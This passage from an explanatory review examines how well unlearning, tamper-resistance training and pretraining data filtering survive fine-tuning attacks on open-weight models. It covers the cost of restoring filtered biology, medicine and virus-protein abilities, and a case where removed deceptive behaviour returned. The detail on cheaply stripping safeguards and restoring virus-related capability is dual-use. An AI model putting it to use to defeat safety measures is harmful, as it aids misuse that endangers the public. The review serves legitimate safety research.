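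Even complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which the information is gone, yet a single step of fine-tuning brings the capability back. It also points out that models with identical behaviour can relearn at different speeds. For example, a toy model with two weights that outputs a·b·x behaves the same at a = 1, b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1. But one small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast. A developer could choose the slow setting, but an attacker could speed up relearning by rescaling the weights or raising the learning rate.

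### Training against attacks

TAR (tampering attack resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), tries to slow relearning directly by making simulated attacks part of the training. The training program repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how much of the unwanted ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. In simplified form, it minimises

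H(A(θ)) + α·L(retain; θ)

where A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, H measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and the second term preserves the model's other abilities. This is expensive. If each simulated attack lasts 50 steps, one update of the safeguard takes more than 50 times the computation of an ordinary update.

Other methods try to leave an attacker with less to work with. RepNoise, or representation noising, trains the model so that harmful text produces activity resembling random noise throughout the network. Circuit breaking pushes the activity for harmful text away from what it was in the original model. A close relative, MLP Breaking, shows the idea in a formula. If h is the current output of an MLP block for a token and h₀ the original output, it minimises the average over forget-set tokens of

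max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

This equals 1 at the start and reaches 0 when the new output is at right angles to the old one. Such methods are often combined with latent adversarial training, in which a second program disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to avoid that behaviour anyway.

Studies of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers tested them, even the best methods resisted only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. In tests by Che and colleagues, RepNoise and circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) lost most of their effect within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and TAR resisted only in a model that could barely write.

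Part of the discrepancy arises because the original tests covered a narrow range of attacks. Qi and colleagues' 2024 retests of RepNoise and TAR showed that a model can strongly resist the particular fine-tuning its developers tried, yet lose almost all of that resistance when the attack changes by as little as a new random seed.

Hossain and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case. For each of nine kinds of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings on each model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic subjects, by no more than 10%. Harm was scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

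In the worst case, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, a version protected by an extension of circuit breaking reached 0.87, and the TAR version reached 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A model this weak is less useful to everyone, including attackers.

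They also applied seven published defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered average harm after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and average harm still reached at least 0.70. These experiments measured refusals and Che and colleagues measured knowledge, so the defences have now done badly on both.

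Some defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, and lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose fine-tuning data includes a few harmful examples. But an attacker has no reason to limit harmful examples to 2%, and even with the tuned defences, harm scores were still at least 0.82 after full-strength fine-tuning.

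Protection can also give way suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes an attempt to remove deception from QwQ, a reasoning model, with a term in the training objective that anticipates relearning. After fine-tuning on ten deceptive examples, only about 4% of the model's answers to new questions were deceptive. After 25 examples, about 84% were. A test that stopped at ten would have made the removal look solid. (This concerns a behaviour, which may return more easily than detailed knowledge.)

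### Changes that fine-tuning reverses slowly

Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for weights that stay unlearned when something disturbs them. It replaces the usual forget loss with the worst value of that loss nearby:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + α·L(retain; θ)

Here F is the forget loss, which is high when the model still has the knowledge, δ is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The result should be a broad region of weights in which the knowledge stays hidden. But fine-tuning can move the weights further than ρ. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with others and found that it reduced relearning only slightly and inconsistently, often with a loss of general ability. The paper promotes a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more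 convincing.

Their own method builds on the finding that fine-tuning undoes some changes to a model much more than others. A model's internal activity varies much more along some directions than others. The directions with the most variation, called the dominant components, tend to reflect features that many texts share, while the minor components reflect details of particular texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and later fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change in the minor components.

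Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·v·T)

where v is the variance of the activity along the direction, T the number of steps and c a constant. Suppose v is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 3% of the change in the second, which would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear near its starting weights, so the formula is better as an explanation than as a forecast.

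Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the model's activity before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the minor ones. CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant components from the gradient instead. Xiao and colleagues tested both methods as Deeb and Roger had, retraining on four-fifths of the forgotten material and testing on the rest. The table shows their results for cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%.

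| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
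| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The result in the last row is impressive because the model relearned little and kept nearly all its general ability. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone achieved little, but a control supports the idea behind it. When the same number of randomly chosen directions were removed instead of the dominant ones, the score after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. On biology, the full combination held the score after retraining to 26.4%, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

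The main limitation is that the retraining material did not include the tested facts. The theory predicts resistance to relearning in this case, because details of one text are hard to reconstruct from others. An attacker who has documents containing the missing facts can train the model on them directly, and the experiment doesn't measure how long that would take.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, leave the unlearning loss alone and change how each training step adjusts the weights. They write the gradient of a weight matrix as

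G = UΣVᵀ

where Σ lists the gradient's strength along a set of independent directions, and then update the weights by UVᵀ, without the strengths. If the gradient has strength 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first. A spectral update moves them equally far along both.

Choi and colleagues report that this reduces relearning, possibly because some of the unlearning now happens in directions that ordinary updates barely affect. These are directions of the gradient, not Xiao and colleagues' components of the activity. The effect on unlearning itself was modest. In a 1-billion-parameter model, their best variant raised gradient difference's combined score for forgetting, privacy and general ability from 0.57 to 0.60 and left NPO's at 0.69. A model retrained without the data scored 0.72.

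*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a form of immunisation, which makes a model's weights a bad starting point for harmful fine-tuning. This version emphasises plateaus, flat regions where the gradient is too small to guide training much. After three passes of fine-tuning on biology text, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO rose from 26% to 51% on the WMDP biology questions, while the immunised version stayed at 26%. Given what happened to RepNoise and TAR, other researchers need to test this result with different learning rates and more data.

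Resistance to all fine-tuning would make an open-weight model much less useful, because people download such models partly to adapt them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) proposes update-matched unlearning, which aims to keep the model easy to adapt. After 891 training updates on sorting news articles by subject, a score for the forgotten material rose by 2.86 points in a model unlearned by gradient difference and by 0.88 points in the update-matched model. The update-matched model also learned the sorting task better (85.2% accuracy against 82.0%). Because the news articles were unrelated to the forgotten material, this shows resistance to accidental recovery.

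### Trading general ability for resistance

Chen and colleagues developed a form of pruning that makes the price of resistance easy to see. Forget-retain pruning looks for large weights whose inputs are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and sets them to zero. Fine-tuning on other subjects then has little effect on those weights. They tried it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, along with RMU and Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning, and fine-tuned each model on the retain set:

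| Method | Cybersecurity before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-retain pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Forget-retain pruning removed the most cybersecurity knowledge, and none of it came back, but the model also lost 12 points on MMLU. An attacker would be more likely to fine-tune on cybersecurity text, which Chen and colleagues did not try on this model.

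They did fine-tune on the forgotten material in their experiments with invented authors. For the smaller Llama model, they mixed that material with text on the remaining authors. This raised the measure of how readily the model reproduced the forgotten answers from 0.055 to 0.104 in the version treated with forget-retain pruning, and from 0.124 to 0.237 in the one treated with selective pruning. In the version treated with RMU, it rose to 0.742. But the forget-retain version scored only 0.384 for general ability, compared with 0.596 for a model never taught the forgotten authors.

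The developer chooses how many weights to delete. In one series of tests, Chen and colleagues increased the share from 0.5% to 10% of the weights in the MLP blocks. The reproduction score after fine-tuning on the remaining authors fell from 0.219 to 0.064, close to the 0.059 of a never-taught model. But general ability before fine-tuning also fell, from 0.544 to 0.143, so much of the apparent resistance at 10% probably comes from the model being broken.

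### Can a developer test durability without fine-tuning?

A quick test would help developers choose between these methods, because every fine-tuning run takes time and covers only one set of settings. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 public models that had been unlearned by eight methods. They gave each model prompts that pointed to an author it was meant to forget, without naming them. When the model didn't name the author, they translated the activity in its middle and later layers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. On their scale, 0 matches a model never taught about the authors and 1 matches the model before unlearning.

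The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more access to the forgotten names than the never-taught model did. Scores varied widely by method, with a median of 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more fully when Song and colleagues fine-tuned them on other forgotten authors, with the never-taught model as the baseline. The audit could not predict which individual facts would return.

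Song and colleagues trained models to get a low score on the audit. The score fell, but fine-tuning then recovered more of the forgotten material than before. The training had hidden the knowledge from the audit. A developer can use such a test to compare finished models, but if the models were trained to score low on it, only actual fine-tuning will show whether the knowledge is harder to recover.

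### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

Distillation avoids the problem of hidden traces by discarding the old weights and training a new network, the student, to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions. Lee and colleagues argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the student acquires the abilities the unlearned model displays but not the suppressed ones.

An unlearned model might give 1948 and 1951 equal probability as the year the World Health Organization was founded, even though the right year, 1948, is still somewhere in its weights. A student that starts from random weights is trained only on those probabilities, which don't distinguish the right year from the wrong one, so it learns to give both years equal probability too. If the unlearning was incomplete and the unlearned model still gives 1948 a slightly higher probability, the student can learn to do the same.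 How well distillation removes the knowledge therefore depends on how well the unlearning suppressed it.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean shows why the starting weights matter. A model that had once known Korean kept its head start in relearning it after being trained to copy an English-only model, whereas a model with random starting weights trained the same way had no head start. This was an ideal case, because the model being copied knew no Korean. A model that copies an unlearned model instead can at best match one trained without the data.

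The drawback is the cost to the developer, who has to teach the student everything else the old model knew and run the old model on all the training text to supply the predictions. If the two models are the same size, running the old one adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 million, and distilling it on the same number of tokens would cost about $2.1 million.

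Distillation therefore takes less compute than pretraining again only if the student needs less than three-quarters as many tokens as pretraining would. That is plausible, because the old model supplies a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the one token that follows in the text. The developer also doesn't have to find every document on the forbidden subject in the pretraining data, as they would with filtering.

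A version that takes less computation starts the student from the unlearned model's weights with random noise mixed in. A little noise leaves most abilities in place, so the student needs less training, but it may also leave enough traces of the removed capability to speed up relearning. More noise erases more of both. The developer can therefore choose how much computation to use to make relearning harder, up to the amount needed to train a fresh student. Even a fresh student can learn the forbidden subject from new documents, so its protection depends on how hard that subject is to teach from scratch.

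## What does it cost to teach a model what was filtered from its training?

If a model never saw a subject in training, fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, so anyone who wants the ability has to teach it from new material. In experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights, this took less than $100 of chip time. That is still very little, though far more than the cent or so it takes to undo most unlearning. The teaching material may cost much more than the chip time, but nobody has measured that cost well.

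A model trained on filtered data can also serve as the never-trained baseline for an unlearned one.

### Models that never saw the biology

The most extensive test on a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of the training data. They used a language model to pick 6,178 technical terms from the biology papers collected for WMDP, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

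For the first 500 billion tokens, they discarded every flagged document, or 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text, they tried two filters. The strong filter again discarded every flagged document (9.4% of the total). The weak filter discarded only the flagged documents that a small classifier also rejected, which were about half of them (5.0% of the total). Training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, or roughly $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

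The table shows the results before any fine-tuning. The first test gives the model all four options. The second gives it only the question, and the scoring program checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
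| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing, and filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge. To rule out that the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about 2 points, so the gap stayed roughly the same.

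The gap was small to begin with, at 8 to 12 points. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. A stronger model would know more of this biology, so filtering would remove more and there would probably be more to relearn.

### How much of it came back?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology by fine-tuning the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this four times for each model, twice with LoRA and twice with full fine-tuning, and averaged the results. The training data suited the test unusually well because the WMDP questions came from the same body of papers.

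O'Brien and colleagues present the result as resistance that lasted the whole run. They plot the scores as curves and report that every model improved, but the filtered ones were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. A model protected by circuit breaking, by contrast, reached the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the run. But Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning recover the performance lost to filtering.

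Both accounts could be true, because the unfiltered model also improved with fine-tuning. If, to use invented numbers, it rose from 43% to 48% while a filtered model rose from 34% to 43%, the filtered model would have regained the 9 points it lost to filtering but would still be 5 points behind. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as resistant if it stays below the fine-tuned unfiltered model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues count it as recovered once it reaches the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The safest conclusion is that the filtered model regained some of the biology knowledge, perhaps as much as filtering had removed, but that 305 million tokens were not enough for it to catch up with an unfiltered model trained on the same papers.

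The run used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. By the formula from the second section, it took about 13 exaFLOPs, which is about 10 hours on one H100 and costs $42. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about $50 for one run, based on the chip-hours that O'Brien and colleagues reported, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that computation is no great obstacle, since anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly do it for several thousand more. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck. Noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, they guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but dangerous material could be much harder to put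 together than papers chosen as a harmless stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect on a model is not well understood.

Filtering had a clearer advantage over circuit breaking against fine-tuning on unrelated text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't improve, as one would expect if their weights contained little dangerous knowledge to uncover. This also means that a company adapting a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

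### When the answer is in the prompt

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

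Circuit breaking helps when the prompt supplies the filtered information, because it disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information came from. Filtered models with circuit breaking added tended to fail the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to prompts containing sample questions and answers, and to direct interference with the model's internal activity.

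But someone who has the weights can attack both defences at once. Fine-tuning weakens the circuit breaking, and a document in the prompt then supplies the information that filtering took out. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this, including those with both defences. So if an attacker has the right document, getting a downloaded model to use it may take no more fine-tuning than removing the circuit breaking, however long it would take to teach the model the subject.

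How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. A model may still be useful for explaining a document or connecting it with others. Their questions didn't test these uses, since a single abstract was enough to answer each one.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, in addition to filtering out the real material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one with drastic changes, and the researchers mixed the results into the last stage of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real biology afterwards, but the method didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone. The false documents often raised the WMDP score. The researchers suspect that text resembling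 biology helped the models guess better, and that rewriting each paper separately never gave them a coherent set of false beliefs.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards useful text and lets some unwanted text through. A medical article contains plenty of ordinary English, and a long article on farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to remove and tried to keep biology, which is close enough to medicine to make the task difficult.

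About 77% of the documents in the training data contained some medical tokens. The document filter discarded 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical. The filter therefore removed useful text and still left medical text in many of the remaining documents.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, and found 600 that concerned medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This was too slow for the whole training set, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it to label the rest.

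They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the whole document but learns nothing from predicting the medical tokens. Training minimises

−Σ (1 − mₜ) · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the classifier has marked it as medical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier marks "catheter" in "The nurse checked the catheter before lunch". Training never rewards the model for predicting "catheter", but the model can still see the word when it predicts "before", and may learn something about it that way. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each marked token with a blank placeholder, at the price of making the remaining text less coherent.

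Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one, and compared this with the computation the filtered model had used. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, meaning that an unfiltered model would have matched the one trained with token removal using less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

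The 7,000 figure is probably less precise than it looks. The largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models beyond the range Rathi and Radford trained. Other tests support the general picture. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

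A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean the subject takes 7,000 times as much training to relearn. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each filtered model, and a model unlearned with RMU, on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For each, they used the learning rate that reached this point fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens. The last column gives the savings score RMU would get if each filtered model were used as the never-trained baseline.

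| Filtered model | Tokens to recover, compared with RMU | Savings score for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many | 0.33 |
| Loss masking | 3 times as many | 0.67 |
| Token removal | 13 times as many | 0.92 |

The estimate of how much RMU removed therefore depends heavily on the baseline. RMU seems to have left only a third of the original learning in place when measured against document filtering, but nearly all of it when measured against token removal. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the document-filtered model had seen a lot of medical text and so had learned some medicine. The same problem could affect any study whose baseline is made with a document filter, although a cleaner division of the data should reduce it. When Shilov and colleagues left out whole categories of Wikipedia articles, the filtered models needed about seven times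 as many steps as RMU.

Filtering also has to start early and make few mistakes. In smaller models, Rathi and Radford found that starting loss masking 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a slight increase in errors weakened the filter substantially. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

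It may be possible to make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the subject. *DETER*, which combines filtering with suppression during pretraining, also used medicine as the subject to remove. Its models needed much more fine-tuning to recover than models trained with document filtering or token filtering, and the gap widened sharply at 521 million weights. Their savings score would be negative with a filtered model as the baseline. Even so, the two largest models recovered well before the fine-tuning reached 0.08% of pretraining.

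### Virus proteins

Protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids, are much smaller than chatbots. Scientists use them to estimate how mutations will affect a protein, but the models might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights, and their usual safeguard is now to leave virus data out of the training.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the most direct measurement of the resources needed to reverse this kind of filtering. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 50 million protein sequences. Their broadest filter removed all virus proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8% of the sequences in total.

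The filter affected large models more than small ones. It raised the prediction error on virus proteins by 0.02 nats (the usual unit for prediction error) at 35 million weights, 0.16 at 650 million and 0.26 at 3 billion. The error on other proteins changed by less than 0.01. The effect was larger in large models because unfiltered models became much better at predicting virus proteins as they grew, while filtered ones improved less.

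Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 435,000 virus proteins. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size on proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, the slowest group to recover. The token figures are based on the steps at which they tested the models.

| Weights | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Chip cost | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
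|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.13 | under 0.13 billion | under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

These are the highest costs in the study, and more worrying abilities cost less to restore. At 650 million weights, recovery cost about $4 to $6 (1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs) for proteins from viruses on government lists of dangerous pathogens, and at most $2 for influenza A and for most other viruses that infect humans. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in virus proteins, which is closer to how people use these models, cost $16 to $23.

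The recovered ability seems to be genuine. Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered 3-billion-weight model and the unfiltered one the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations. The two then performed almost identically on virus proteins left out of that training. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-virus proteins, but the decline was less than a tenth of the improvement on virus proteins.

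Training on permitted data restored part of the ability too. After further training on measurements from non-virus proteins alone, the filtered model closed 63% of its original gap in predicting mutation effects in virus proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a sizeable difference remained.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also pretrained them for less than a third as long as the original developers of this type of model did. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a longer run would probably have left more to relearn.

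### A filtered genome model

The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. Anyone can download the model, so outside researchers could test a filter meant as a real safeguard. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded virus genomes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of the abilities that the filter was supposed to prevent.

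*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test on the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 that needed even less. The researchers trained the model on a small collection of related viruses, and it quickly generalised to the type of virus they were interested in. The training took 50 steps and less than an hour on one H100, or under $4 at the price used above.

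Neither result shows how much of the missing ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. An improvement after 50 steps is therefore a weaker result than the full recovery that Maiwald and colleagues measured, and the two costs aren't directly comparable.

The studies also seem to differ on how much a model can learn about one virus from data on others. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only the families of viruses that infect humans, the models still performed poorly on those families despite having trained on many others. Princeton's researchers found that models generalised quickly from a virus's relatives. Most likely, a model learns much more from data on close relatives than on distant ones. If so, withholding data on a few dangerous viruses would achieve little while data on their close relatives remained available.

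### Are larger models more expensive to teach?

Two of the studies that measured recovery at several model sizes seem to contradict each other. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share increased with size, and note the disagreement.

Much of the conflict probably comes from how the two studies set their training budgets. If R is the number of tokens needed for recovery and D the number used in pretraining, then

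share = R / D

Rathi and Radford trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per weight, the amount that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, so their smallest model trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and their largest on about 36 billion. Because D grows in proportion to model size, the share falls unless R grows at least as fast. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so any increase in R raised the share.

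In the paper's experiments, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose by a factor of 2 to 5 as the models grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights. Had the pretraining data also grown 20-fold, recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of what it was. This estimate is rough because the amount of pretraining also affects how much there is to recover. In the 650-million-weight model, the damage from filtering more than doubled between 25,000 and 150,000 steps of pretraining. A small model trained on less data would have had less to relearn, so the share would have fallen by less than estimated.

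The subjects also differ. Medical text in ordinary prose shares most of its grammar and much of its vocabulary with the text that remains after filtering, which may help a large language model learn it quickly. Nobody has trained protein and text models on matching budgets, so it isn't clear whether the difference in subject would be enough to make the results disagree.

Both studies found that filtering has a bigger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, and larger models did improve more with each step of fine-tuning. But they also started further behind the unfiltered model, and up to 650 million weights this gap outweighed the faster improvement, so larger models needed more tokens. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the ranges for tokens needed overlap, so the number may have stopped rising.

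For someone restoring an ability, the total computation required matters more than its share of the pretraining computation. If one model takes 900 times as much computation to pretrain as a smaller one, and the share needed for recovery is ten times lower, recovery still takes 90 times as much. In the protein experiments, the computation needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold between the two largest model sizes. Most of this increase could be due to the larger model using 4.1 times as much computation per token.

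Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If a model with a trillion weights also needed a billion tokens to recover, and used all its weights for every token, the fine-tuning would take about 6,000 exaFLOPs and cost $20,000. The price would be lower for the many large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and higher if the model had more to relearn. The largest filtered models in these experiments had about 7 billion weights, so any figure for a model more than a hundred times that size is very uncertain.

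## How does this compare with relearning in people and animals?

People and animals also relearn things faster than they first learned them, even when an ordinary test suggests that nothing is left. People relearning lists of syllables save about half the original effort after 20 minutes, and between 9% and 26% of it after a month. For language models unlearned with RMU, the saving is between 33% and 92%, depending on the baseline. These measurements are too different to rank, but the research on people and animals helps in interpreting the results for models, because it shows that relearning can be fast for reasons other than a surviving memory.

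### Ebbinghaus's lists

Ebbinghaus was the only subject of his experiments. He tried tones, digits and verses from Byron's *Don Juan*, then settled on invented syllables, which vary less in meaning. Each list had eight rows of 13 syllables. He learned one row at a time, reading it aloud at 150 syllables a minute until he could recite it twice running without a mistake. Between 20 minutes and 31 days later, he relearned the list to the same standard. The work took him seven months.

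Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the subject. He was 22 and spent about 70 hours over 75 days on lists of Dutch-sounding syllables, which he learned until he could recite each row once. He first practised on 33 other lists so that general improvement at the task would not look like savings. Murre and Dros compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of a 1991 German replication. The table gives each person's savings score as a percentage.

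| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.9% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 18.4% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 9.0% |

Most of the forgetting happened early. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by 22 percentage points between 20 minutes and 9 hours, and by 7 between 2 days and 31 days. But Mack and Dros both had higher savings after one day than after nine hours. Murre and Dros think sleep may have strengthened the memories, though they say nobody has established this for experiments of this kind.

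Dros's low score after 31 days, about 9%, depends heavily on how it is measured. He learned all ten lists for that delay near the start of the experiment, when he was faster. His learning time then rose by an average of 2.67 seconds per list each day, so part of what looks like forgetting was a general slowdown. Correcting for the slowdown raises his score to 13.7%. Counting repetitions instead of seconds, without the correction, lowers it to 4.1%.

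Ebbinghaus also measured what happens when learning stops early. According to Murre and Chessa, he read each list a fixed number of times, from 0 to 64, on one day and learned it fully the next. Lists he had not read took 1,270 seconds to learn, while those he had read 64 times took 454. Each reading took about 40 seconds on the first day and saved roughly 13 seconds on the second, with no clear difference between early and late readings. The time saved was about a third of the time spent reading, which matches his savings score of 34% after one day.

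The experiment suggests that each minute of study added about the same amount to his learning, so his savings scores can be compared with one another.

### Memories too weak to recall

Savings can reveal a memory that recall and recognition miss, because those tests only detect memories above a certain strength. Suppose reciting a row requires a memory strength of 10 and recognising it requires 5. If the memory has faded to 4, a person fails both tests, just like someone who has never seen the row. But relearning has to add only 6 units instead of 10, so the savings score is 40%. Murre and Dros describe savings as a forerunner of modern tests of implicit memory, which measure the effects of memories people don't know they have. Researchers still use the method to measure how much people retain of a foreign language they no longer speak.

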